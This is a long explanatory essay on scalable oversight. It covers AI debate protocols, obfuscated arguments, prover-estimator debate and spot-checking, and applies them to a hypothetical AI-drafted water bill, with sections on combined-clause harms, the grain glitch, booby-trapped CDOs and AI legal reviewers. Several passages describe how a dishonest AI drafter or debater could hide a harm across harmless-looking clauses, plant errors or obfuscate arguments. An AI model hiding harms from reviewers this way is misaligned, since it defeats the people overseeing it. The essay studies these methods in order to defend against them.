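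The judge examines one small part of the argument but learns something about all of it. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained why in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. An attacker trying to win will challenge a wrong step if there is one, so if the step it challenges turns out to be sound, the judge can be more confident in the steps nobody examined. A single debate shows little, because the attacker may have argued badly, so the plan is to train both systems on the judge's verdicts over many debates until they are good at finding each other's mistakes.

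In theory, a judge can settle a debate about a long argument by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers an argument made of simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. With 1,000 steps, the judge reads ten binary digits to identify that step (2^10 is 1,024) and three more to check its result against its two inputs. An argument with s steps takes about log₂(s) + 3 digits, so a million steps would take only 23. But this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the second debater can always find the error.

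Drafting a law is a standard example in this research. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by researchers who developed a later version of debate, cites Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained enormous power in New York by writing a few key phrases into state laws. According to Robert Caro's biography, the legislators who sponsored and passed these laws did not know how much power they were giving him. The post suggests that debate could supply an equally skilled "anti-Robert Moses" to join the drafting.

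### Debates between people

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trying out debate in 2020 with people in every role. Debaters who knew physics argued over physics problems in front of judges recruited online, who knew less. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters found ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the new rules made each side state a set of claims and then continue with one that the other side had disputed. Others made claims that were all true but misleading together, so the rules also let the honest side debate whether the claims supported the answer.

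Vague language was harder to deal with, because a debater could say something ambiguous and decide later what it meant. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a copy saved at the moment of the statement. That copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. Human debaters cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

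Counting wins also rewarded false confidence. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99 percent will look better than an honest opponent 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead.

The researchers could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. They found that a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied, including a question about icebergs and another about a train on a circular track. Even early in a debate, nobody could tell which half of the argument contained the mistake.

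Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about thirty claims each before they were half written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have ruined the whole argument. To favor the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

An expert may also be unable to give a short argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be confident for reasons they cannot explain in steps a layperson could check. A water engineer may know from thirty years of experience that testing every five years is not enough, but "this looks wrong to me" is unlikely to persuade a judge who is reading an argument with several hundred tidy steps.

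These experiments were informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for them, and a reply under the 2020 post says nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. The experiments are good evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in ordinary language, but weak evidence of how often a capable opponent would fail to answer such arguments.

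### A number that is hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes. A quick test can show that the number has smaller factors without finding them. Finding them is far harder, and a widely used form of encryption relies on that difficulty.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors apart from 1 and itself. It divides the possible factors into those below some value X and those above it, and claims that neither group contains a factor. The honest debater knows from the quick test that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't say which because it doesn't know where a factor lies.

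If the debaters keep dividing the range until it has 1,000 parts, at most two of them contain a factor. A judge who checks a part at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong with the claim about it. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works, and the two complaints sound alike to a judge who knows no mathematics.

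Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a proof about the test is fairly easy to check, so failing to find an error in it is good evidence that it has none. Finding factors is known to be hard, so failing to find one is not good evidence that none exists. Their physics arguments worried them more because those arguments had no similar feature to show that a flaw might be hidden.

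### How many steps to check

Suppose a safety case has 1,000 steps and one wrong step is enough to make its conclusion false. If exactly one step is wrong and reviewers check 50 at random, they have a 5 percent chance of finding it. To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to check 950.

Random checks work far better if the conclusion can be false only when many steps are wrong. With 20 wrong steps, the probability that 50 checks miss all of them is

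(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (931/981) ≈ 0.355,

so reviewers find at least one with probability just under 65 percent. With 150 checks, this rises to about 96 percent.

Checks that find no errors therefore mean little unless reviewers know how many errors a false argument would contain. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking the safety case is as likely to be false as true, then checks 50 steps and finds nothing wrong. If a false case would contain one error, she should still give it a 49 percent chance of being false. If a false case would contain 20 errors, the chance falls to 26 percent after 50 clean checks and 4 percent after 150. These figures assume that she recognizes a wrong step when she sees it.

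Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. They believed many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### From a puzzle to a law

In the water example, the argument is the case that clause 230 does no harm, not the bill itself. A very short bill can depend on a very long argument, so limiting the length of bills would not help. The argument also settles only the question it addresses, so even a perfect case about lead would not rule out a harm that arises from several other clauses together.

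Neither debater could locate the flaws in Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, but a drafter could locate an error it had planted, such as one false corrosion figure among hundreds of true ones. A reader raised this possibility in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar systems with the same knowledge, so neither should be able to hide information from the other. He expected a stronger or very different system to find arguments that the other could not defend against. A city would therefore lose this protection if it used a cheap, weaker system to review the work of the best drafter available.

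A law also acts through courts and officials, so many steps in an argument about it are predictions, such as how a judge will read the word "reasonable" or whether an inspector will follow up a bad test. Nobody can check these conclusively before the vote, and small disagreements about them can greatly change how likely the conclusion is. If an argument needs 50 independent predictions to come true, its conclusion has a 61 percent chance of holding when each prediction is 99 percent likely, but only a 13 percent chance when each is 96 percent likely. However, officials can sometimes keep an error in the argument from causing harm. A health inspector who suspects lead might order extra tests even if clause 230 does not require them.

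Voters can repeal a law that turns out badly, and they don't have to find the wrong step in the safety case if they can measure the lead in their water. This puts them in a better position than in the factoring puzzle, but clause 230 cuts back the tests that would reveal the mistake. Five years could pass before anyone noticed, and repeal would not undo the harm to children who drank the water.

Voters also don't have to decide whether the safety case is true. If they cannot check it, they can vote no and keep the annual tests, and they lose little by doing so. But the same caution would be harmful if existing law were the dangerous option. Suppose a bill replaced lead pipes with a material that really was safe, and only an equally long argument could show it. Voters who rejected every argument they could not check would vote to keep the lead pipes.

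### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring a complete argument at the start. Their motivating example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Asking experts to read an entire law for every training example would be far too expensive. Their protocol, in its simplest form, is:

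1. The first system writes out the full argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. The second system points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. The second system wins if the step is wrong, and the first wins if it is right.

The honest side can provably win with little more computing than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. For a contract, a person might need to see only a few sentences.

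People sometimes disagree about whether a step is right, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. The first system states how likely a person is to accept each step, and if its opponent objects to one of these figures, the judge tests it by asking people. The number of judgments this requires grows with K², where K measures how much small changes in the probabilities affect the conclusion. The protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For an argument with 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100, but it could be in the thousands if nearly every step were essential.

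Both versions require the first system to write out the full argument. An AI system may reach its conclusion by shortcuts it learned from vast amounts of data, and a version that a person could follow may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers expanding only the part in dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps, but the debaters could write out the original 1,000 and explain only one of them, for a total of 2,000. However, the second system has to know which step to pick, so obfuscated arguments become possible again.

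The same post suggests a way to test whether the first system has the knowledge it claims. In the factoring example, its opponent could multiply two primes it chose and ask a fresh copy of the first system whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy gives a confident wrong answer, the opponent can prove the answer wrong. Opponents of clause 230 could similarly simulate a water network with a lead problem they had planted, and ask the drafter's system whether the network was safe.

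This would work only if the system could not tell the test from the real case. The post also describes a cryptographic problem for which nobody can easily make up questions with known answers. A commenter pointed out that the first system could reply that it didn't know, and the response acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make the idea work.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

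A newer protocol doesn't require anyone to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the system that makes the argument the prover. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate about clause 230 would go as follows:

1. The prover claims that testing every five years is safe. The estimator puts the probability of this at, say, 30 percent. The prover receives a small reward, which is larger the more probability the estimator gives to its answer.
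2. The prover says whether the 30 percent is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims that would together settle it. The estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
4. The scoring compares the 30 percent with what the new probabilities imply for the original claim. If they imply 50 percent, the estimator has contradicted itself by 20 points. The prover gains in proportion if it said "too low" and loses as much if it said "too high".
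5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two systems repeat the process for it. Each new round carries larger rewards.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the verdict, and whether the prover had named the direction of the error correctly.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

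Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. In the older form of debate, the opponent has to choose one to attack, and it chooses wrongly nine times in ten. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 percent probability of being true while also holding that one of them is certainly false. This is consistent with its estimate that the conclusion is false, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. If the prover continues with a true subclaim, the estimator's probability for it is off by only 10 points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point, and after a third round to a tenth of a point, although the argument now has 1,000 parts.

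An honest prover could have the opposite problem. If a true conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, the estimator can give each one a 95 percent chance and still give the conclusion only 50 percent. Each of the ten figures is close to the truth, so the prover has little to gain by challenging any one of them.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to stable arguments. An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

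Pr(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × ε.

When ten subclaims are all essential, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20 percent chance of being overturned.

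They expect many legal arguments to be stable too, because these often combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. The case for clause 230 could be stable if it relied on lead records from a hundred cities that already test every five years. An argument about what a law's wording does is less likely to be stable, because a single exception or misplaced comma can reverse the answer.

Under the main theorem, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument, whatever the estimator does. If ρ is 2 and d is 3, that minimum is 1/16. If a prover always lies, some estimator with not too much more computing power than the prover can keep the prover's average reward close to zero, even when the argument is unstable. Training that rewards both systems this way should therefore favor provers that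 almost always answer correctly.

This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it does not rule out a wrong verdict on a particular bill. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar one. The proof's bound on the estimator's effort also includes a factor that rises from 64 with two subclaims per round to about a billion with ten.

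The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected text is dated July 2026.

### Does the newer protocol change much?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. People could always keep out the false ones by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but they would also reject true arguments that look the same. She said the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. For instance, it gives no guarantee for a long proof that needs every step to be right.

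Irving agreed with her. He said that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so the UK's AI Security Institute, where he then worked, hoped to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested that the result might still be new to most people who had thought about obfuscated arguments, since they may not have realized that only the acceptance of true arguments was at risk.

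Barnes also acknowledged that the problem might be rare in practice, because obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims and honest debaters may usually be able to find a stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

Her objection matters less for a referendum than for a system that has to answer every question put to it. If the drafter cannot make a stable case for clause 230, the city keeps its annual tests. A city with tolerable laws can accept losing some good bills this way, but the same caution would do more harm in a city whose pipes are bursting.

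The protocol also relies on a fair judge in the last round. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Irving called systematic bias a big issue that some protocols might only partly reduce. Such a bias seems likely if the judges are voters during a campaign, since many will already have taken a side.

### Checking a single drafter

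Debate needs two systems of similar ability, one of them arguing for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is always realistic and ask how a person could check a single AI system that has, for example, written a long legal contract.

They show that a few spot checks can be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share ε of the human judgments behind it are wrong. The number of judgments the checker needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε and hardly depends on the argument's length. If a conclusion would stay the same with errors in 2 percent of its steps, 1/ε is 50, whether the argument has 1,000 steps or 100,000. More checks bring more confidence, as in the earlier calculation. The protocol also commits the system to its answers in advance, so it cannot change them after learning which ones the checker picked.

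Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such shortcut exists for every argument. If the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, the checker may have to go through all of them.

To make a conclusion more robust, Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and accepting the majority's answer. This would help with careless judges, but it would not protect a safety case that depends on every step. If five people judge each of 1,000 steps, the system needs to misreport only three of the 5,000 answers, all about the same step, to change the conclusion. Lead measurements from other cities would help more, because they could support clause 230 even if one of the corrosion calculations were wrong.

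## Can a harm be impossible to find even for someone who reads everything?

Anyone can understand each of the three reservoir clauses in the Water Services Bill, so plainer wording would not reveal the harm they do together. An honest expert who explained them one at a time would not reveal it either, because a reviewer has to consider all three at once to see it.

### Harmless clauses that do harm together

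Clause 417 defines low water as an emergency, clause 88 exempts emergency charges from the regulator's approval, and clause 903 delegates control of the reservoir to the operator. Lawyers routinely write definitions, exemptions and delegated powers.

The operator needs all three clauses to drain the reservoir and charge customers for whatever works it likes. If the bill didn't define low water as an emergency, the operator would have to wait for a burst main. If the operator had to ask the regulator, the regulator could refuse the charge. And if a public engineer controlled the reservoir, it would fall below 60 percent only in a dry spell, when emergency works might be necessary.

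Let h be the harm that a group of clauses does. Clauses a, b and c have a combined effect if

h(a) = h(b) = h(c) = 0, but h(a, b, c) > 0.

The effect is hardest to find when every pair of clauses is harmless, as well as every clause alone. The reservoir clauses come close to this, but clauses 88 and 417 together would give the operator slightly too much freedom over what it charges in a dry summer, even if someone else controlled the reservoir. That might give a careful reader her first clue.

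A bill with 1,000 clauses contains 499,500 pairs of clauses (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and 166,167,000 triples (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6). At two minutes each, checking the pairs would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and checking the triples would take almost 2,800 years. A bill ten times as long has about a thousand times as many triples.

Dividing the reading among volunteers works well for finding harms in single clauses but badly for finding harms that come from combinations. If 1,000 volunteers each read five random clauses, the chance that any of them sees both clauses of a given pair is about 2 percent, and the chance that any of them sees all three reservoir clauses is about 1 in 17,000. If each volunteer reads 50 clauses, which takes an hour and forty minutes, these chances rise to 91 percent and 11 percent, but a volunteer who sees the clauses still has to notice the connection.

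A bill's clauses can also combine with laws already in force. If the relevant statutes contain 50,000 clauses, a 1,000-clause bill adds 50 million pairs of one new clause and one old one.

The drafter doesn't need to do this search, because it can start from an intended harm and divide it among several clauses. A system trained on reviewers' approval might also produce harms that come from several clauses together without planning them. If reviewers check each clause separately and reject any draft with a bad one, the harmful drafts that pass will tend to be those with no single bad clause.

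### The grain glitch

The US Congress produced a real combined effect, apparently by accident, in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which became law on December 22, 2017. The Act repealed an older tax deduction that farmers' cooperatives could pass on to their members, according to a Senate Finance Committee summary, and created a new one for many kinds of business in section 199A.

Tidgren's *The 199A Deduction*, an analysis for Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, describes how the new section treated two kinds of farmer. A farmer who sold grain to a private company could deduct 20 percent of her net business income, up to 20 percent of her taxable income. A farmer who sold through a cooperative could deduct 20 percent of her "qualified cooperative dividends", up to all of her taxable income.

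The word "dividends" suggests a share of the cooperative's profits, and farmdoc daily (2018), a University of Illinois publication, considered a deduction for such profits fairly uncontroversial. But the act's definition also included "per-unit retain allocations", a term from elsewhere in the tax code. On a plain reading, that term covered what a cooperative paid a farmer for the grain itself, so the 20 percent deduction applied to her sales before she subtracted any expenses.

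In Tidgren's example, a farmer sells grain for $300,000, spends $180,000 and has a taxable income of $108,000. She can deduct $21,600 if she sells to a private company and $60,000 if she sells to a cooperative.

This gap required both the wide definition and the loose limit. The ordinary limit of 20 percent of taxable income would have capped the cooperative member's deduction at $21,600 too. If "dividends" had meant only profits, a $10,000 share of them would have given her a deduction of $2,000.

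Larger farms could do even better. In *The ‘Grain Glitch’ Needs to Be Fixed*, a paper for the Tax Foundation think tank, Greenberg calculated that a farmer with $2 million of sales and $1.6 million of expenses would owe no federal tax on the remaining $400,000. He also described a possible tax shelter in which a wealthy New York landlord could pay $100,000 for a tenth of an unprofitable North Dakota farm and save $148,000 in tax every year.

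Accountants and grain industry leaders discovered the problem in early 2018, according to Rural Radio Network. *New tax law could give cooperatives advantage over private grain companies* (Clayton, 2018) reported on January 12 that Congress had added the language in December to help cooperatives. By then its sponsors, Senators John Thune and John Hoeven, had acknowledged that it had unintended consequences.

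President Trump signed a fix on March 23 that applied from the start of the year. Tidgren points out in *"Fix" to Grain Glitch is Now Law* that it took up 17 pages at the end of a 2,232-page spending act and made the section even more complicated. Two years after the discovery, cooperatives were still asking the Treasury for changes, because the deduction might now raise some of their members' taxes.

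The sponsors missed the glitch, but other people found it less than three weeks after the signing. They had unusually good reasons to look. Accountants had to work out the deduction for their clients, and private grain companies stood to lose their suppliers. A water customer with a slightly higher bill has much less reason to trace it back through three clauses. The quick discovery is also weak evidence about combined effects in general, since the undiscovered ones can't be counted.

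### Lemons in plain sight

A reader with enough time could have found the grain glitch before the vote. But *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed that a seller can hide bad assets among many financial products so that no buyer with realistic computing power can detect them, even when the contents of every product are public. The proof depends on an assumption that computer scientists consider plausible but have not proved.

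The products are collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which pool many loans and pass on the repayments to investors. The seller sorts its loans into classes, such as mortgages to similar borrowers in one state. Some classes are lemons, whose loans always default, and only the seller knows which ones. In the simplest version, each loan outside the lemon classes defaults with probability 1/2, and a CDO pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

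Suppose a CDO contains 10,000 loans and pays unless more than 5,150 of them default. Without lemons, about 5,000 will default, with a standard deviation of 50, so the CDO fails about 0.1 percent of the time. If the seller replaces 600 of the loans (6 percent) with lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,300 and the CDO fails about 99.9 percent of the time. In their shorter 2011 article of the same title, Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which a fairly small bloc can swing the result by voting the same way while everyone else votes at random.

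The seller creates many CDOs at once and concentrates the lemons in some of them, which Arora and colleagues call planting a booby trap. Buyers can see which classes each CDO draws on but not which are lemons, so they have to look for a group of CDOs that draw suspiciously often on the same group of classes.

In a diagram of the task, one row of dots represents the CDOs, another represents the classes, and a line joins each CDO to every class it uses. A seller who mixed the loans at random would spread the lines evenly. A booby trap is a group of CDOs and classes with too many lines between them. Computer scientists call the task of telling these two diagrams apart the planted dense subgraph problem.

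A buyer with unlimited computing power could test every possible set of lemons, but with 20 lemons among 1,000 classes there are about 3 × 10^41 sets. One faster method is to count the classes that each pair of CDOs shares, since two rigged CDOs tend to share more than two ordinary ones. But a seller who knows such methods can make the patch just sparse enough to escape them.

How much buyers lose depends on how the CDOs pay out. Ordinary CDOs lose value gradually as loans default. If each class supplies C loans and the lemons would cost n to someone who bought all the loans directly, a buyer who could rule out a trap would lose roughly n/C. A real buyer could lose roughly n/√C. With 100 loans in each class, and ignoring constants, those losses are 1 percent and 10 percent of n. With all-or-nothing CDOs like the one in the example, buyers can lose more than n.

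### How strong is the result?

Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient method can tell a rigged arrangement from a random one when the trap's size and density are within a certain range. CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on a Princeton University blog, described the buyer's problem as NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, but typical cases of them can still be easy. Barak replied under the post that the paper needs a stronger assumption, that typical cases are hard too. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary on the 2011 article, notes that this assumption is less standard and could turn out to be false.

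Another reader objected that nobody had measured how long the search would take for CDOs of realistic size, and that an approximate answer might be good enough for a buyer. Barak agreed that the paper had not studied real derivatives, but he expected the complications of real markets to make detection harder. He added that people in the industry relied on simulations that would miss a trap.

In the simplest model, buyers can identify a lemon class once they have lost money, because every loan in it has defaulted. A subtler seller would use lemons whose losses could pass for bad luck. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, the default rate is anywhere from 20 to 80 percent in a good class and from 50 to 80 percent in a lemon class, so half of the good classes look just like lemons.

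CITP's post claims that a buyer cannot prove tampering even after the losses, but Arora and colleagues did not prove this from their main assumption. They proved a weaker result in a modified model, under a different assumption. In that model, buyers may be able to tell that the arrangement is not random, but they cannot find the trap.

Dishonest sellers may not need such sophisticated methods. The 2011 article recounts the US Securities and Exchange Commission's allegation that Goldman Sachs filled a product called Abacus with especially bad mortgages, working with an investor who was betting against it. Two banks bought parts of Abacus without knowing how Goldman had chosen the mortgages, and lost almost $1 billion within months. If the allegation was right, the buyers were missing a simple fact, the investor's role in choosing the mortgages, which they could not have discovered with any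 amount of computing.

Nobody knows a short, general way to prove that an arrangement contains no trap, so buyers may distrust even honest sellers.

### Requiring a safe pattern

Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes restricting the seller so that buyers don't have to search for dense patches. Checking an arbitrary arrangement for them may be hopeless, but mathematicians can construct particular arrangements, called expander graphs, and prove that they have none. The seller would have to use one of these but could still choose which asset goes where, and buyers could easily check that the overall pattern matched. A regulator could impose the rule, or sellers could adopt it to attract buyers.

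In an expander graph, any small group of assets is spread across almost as many different CDOs as possible. Suppose each asset belongs to 100 CDOs. Ten assets can appear in at most 1,000 different CDOs, and in a good expander they might appear in at least 950 wherever the seller places them. The seller therefore cannot concentrate the lemons in a few CDOs.

More generally, suppose each asset belongs to d CDOs and every group of k assets, up to some maximum size, reaches at least (d − Δ)k of them. Zuckerman proves that moving the lemons around can change the total value of the slices sold to buyers by at most

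2Δ/d

of the whole loss that the lemons cause. In the example d is 100 and Δ is 5, so the limit is 10 percent.

This removes most of the profit a seller can make by placing lemons cleverly, but the product can still contain lemons. If every asset were a lemon, buyers would lose their money even if the seller followed the required pattern perfectly. Zuckerman also leaves open the case of CDOs built from other CDOs, where Arora and colleagues found that a trap could destroy nearly all of the product's value.

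### From contracts to statutes

Reviewers of a statute have more to work with than buyers of CDOs. In Arora and colleagues' model, one class of loans looks like another, so buyers can only examine which classes are linked to which CDOs. Clauses have meanings that a reader can follow from one to the next. A reader who wonders what counts as an emergency in clause 88 can look up the definition in clause 417, see that it depends on the reservoir, and ask who controls the reservoir.

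Checking only clauses that share a defined term or a cross-reference makes the search much smaller. If each clause in a 1,000-clause bill is linked to ten others in this way, reviewers have 5,000 pairs to check instead of 499,500, and at most 45,000 linked triples. At two minutes each, the triples would take 1,500 hours, or an hour and a half for each of 1,000 volunteers. Reviewers can also work backwards from a harm, such as a higher charge. Perhaps only thirty clauses let the operator charge anyone, and a reviewer can check what would raise the charge under each one.

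But some links between clauses don't appear in the text. Suppose clause 417 defined an emergency by the pressure at a gauge in Mill Lane, and clause 903 put the operator in charge of a pumping station three miles away. The clauses would share no important words, and only someone who knew the pipes would realize that the pumps control the pressure. The drafter's advantage would come from private knowledge of the city, much as the CDO seller's comes from knowing which classes are lemons.

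Most harms from a law also require somebody to act. A CDO fails when borrowers stop paying, without the seller doing anything more. But the water operator has to lower the reservoir, declare an emergency and send out the bills, which leaves records that a journalist or regulator could examine. Similarly, farmers could benefit from the grain glitch only by claiming the deduction on their tax returns.

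Records may still not show why something happened. If the operator drains the reservoir in a dry year, the result looks much like a drought, just as a lemon class can look like a good one that was unlucky. Customers might know they paid too much but be unable to show that anyone planned it.

A contrived law could hide its effects even from someone who read all of it. Arora and colleagues describe a contract whose payout depends on whether next January's unemployment rate matches the last digit of a factor of a 1,000-digit number. The person who made the number by multiplying two others could estimate the contract's value, but even Goldman Sachs could not. A drafter could set water charges in the same way, although voters would presumably question why the bill contained a 1,000-digit number.

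Nobody has proved or disproved that an ordinary-looking law can hide a harm from every reviewer with realistic computing power. Nor has anyone proved that a required format for statutes would give a guarantee like Zuckerman's.

The finance result would apply most directly to a long schedule that sorts people or places into groups. Suppose Schedule 9 divides 80,000 households among 400 repair pools, and everyone in a pool pays a surcharge if more than a certain number of its pipes fail. The operator knows from a survey which streets have the worst pipes. It could put enough households from those streets into some pools to push those pools over the limit, while the schedule still looked like a random list. The surcharge is all-or-nothing, like the payout of the CDOs that were most profitable to rig.

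Four hundred pools would probably not defeat a determined search, since the theory concerns very large numbers. The city could also demand the survey before the vote. Once residents knew which streets had bad pipes, they could count the households from those streets in each pool.

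## How well do AI reviewers find what a drafter has hidden?

An AI system can read all 1,000 clauses of the Water Services Bill in minutes, and running it again with a different question costs little. A newspaper, an opposing campaign or one suspicious voter could therefore do work that would take a person 33 hours. If AI reviewers read well enough, drafters will no longer be able to hide provisions by making a bill long.

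That would largely stop provisions from going unnoticed because a bill is long. Clause 612, on cutting off households, and the football ground lease in clause 750 are plainly worded, so a competent AI reviewer should report them on its first pass. It could also expose a shrouded attribute when the bill contains the numbers, as Schedule 7 does for the rising water charge. It cannot find the price of a meter in a tariff the operator hasn't published, although it can point out that the price is missing.

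Being able to read a lot of text with little effort helps AI reviewers much less when an argument is obfuscated. Every step of the safety case for clause 230 would still look sound to them, and the theory of debate provides no guarantee for an argument that depends on every step being right.

Effects that arise from several clauses together are harder to find. At five seconds each, one AI system would need about 26 years to check all 166 million triples of clauses in the bill, but 1,000 copies would finish in about ten days. However, if the copies wrongly objected to one triple in a thousand, they would raise about 166,000 false alarms, and any warning about the reservoir would be mixed in with them.

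### Searching a large body of law

AI reviewers do best when someone has told them exactly what to look for. In 1982 the US Justice Department tried to count the federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only guess at roughly 3,000. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes STARA, an AI system that searches the whole US Code, about 33 million words. STARA found 514 criminal provisions that the most comprehensive earlier survey had missed, lengthening the list by 35 percent.

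STARA splits the code into passages of about 1,000 words and attaches the definitions and headings that each passage depends on. A keyword filter picks out several thousand candidates, and a language model checks each one against the user's description. Surani and colleagues kept the passages short because the model became unreliable on provisions of more than 2,000 words. Short passages suit a search for single provisions, but the three reservoir clauses would probably fall in different passages, and the model would not check them together unless a definition or cross-reference connected them.

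*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) reports a harder test, which put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to STARA and two commercial research tools. The correct answers came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling.

| Tool | Answers correct | Existing provisions found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
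| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |

Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions, and half of what Westlaw AI reported was wrong. The lawyers had also made mistakes, such as overlooking laws in five states on helping unemployed people start businesses. After Afane and colleagues corrected for such omissions, STARA's accuracy rose to 92 percent and the share of provisions it found rose to 89 percent. They didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, and some of the researchers had helped build STARA, so the real gap between STARA and the commercial tools may be smaller.

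Even with the corrections, STARA missed about one provision in nine. The tools also misread exceptions and confused related legal concepts, even though nobody had written these laws to get past an AI reviewer. A drafter who wanted to hide something could put it in an exception.

STARA also finds only what its user thinks to define. A reviewer who asked for every clause that lets the operator charge customers would probably get clause 88, but she would have little reason to ask who controls the reservoir.

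### Working out what a law does

A reviewer who has found the right clauses still has to work out their consequences. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 invented tax cases, using nine sections of the US tax code that earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. An answer counted only if it was right to the nearest dollar. GPT-5 got 76 right, and OpenAI's older o3 model got 56.

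The o3 model did better when it translated the law and the facts into a logic program and separate software did the reasoning. It then got 75 cases right and 15 wrong, and gave no usable answer in the other 10. An AI reviewer that sometimes gives no answer could be more useful than one that always answers confidently, because people would know which clauses still needed a lawyer.

Tax avoidance schemes are closer to a hidden harm, since many depend on how several rules work together. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assembled 36 known schemes, each taking an expert at least nine hours to write out and verify. Two of them exploited flaws in the 2017 tax act, which also contained the grain glitch.

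Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave the models the relevant legal text, the background facts and the steps of each of 36 schemes, then asked whether the scheme might achieve its goals. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 answered yes for 35 schemes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34. The researchers then changed one step in each scheme so that it would certainly fail, but o3 still rated 12 viable, Gemini 14 and Claude 20.

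A model that says yes too readily would give a city false alarms if asked whether the operator could exploit a group of clauses, and might give it false reassurance if asked whether the bill was safe. The test was also easier than reviewing a bill in one respect, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant passages from many pages of law.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also asked two older models to invent schemes. A tax expert gave the top grade to 11 of the 36 from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be entirely new. When models graded a sample of the schemes, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's. The best rank correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean a perfect match. AI could be useful sooner to a drafter who can pay experts to pick out the few schemes that work than to a reviewer who needs a reliable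 verdict on every clause.

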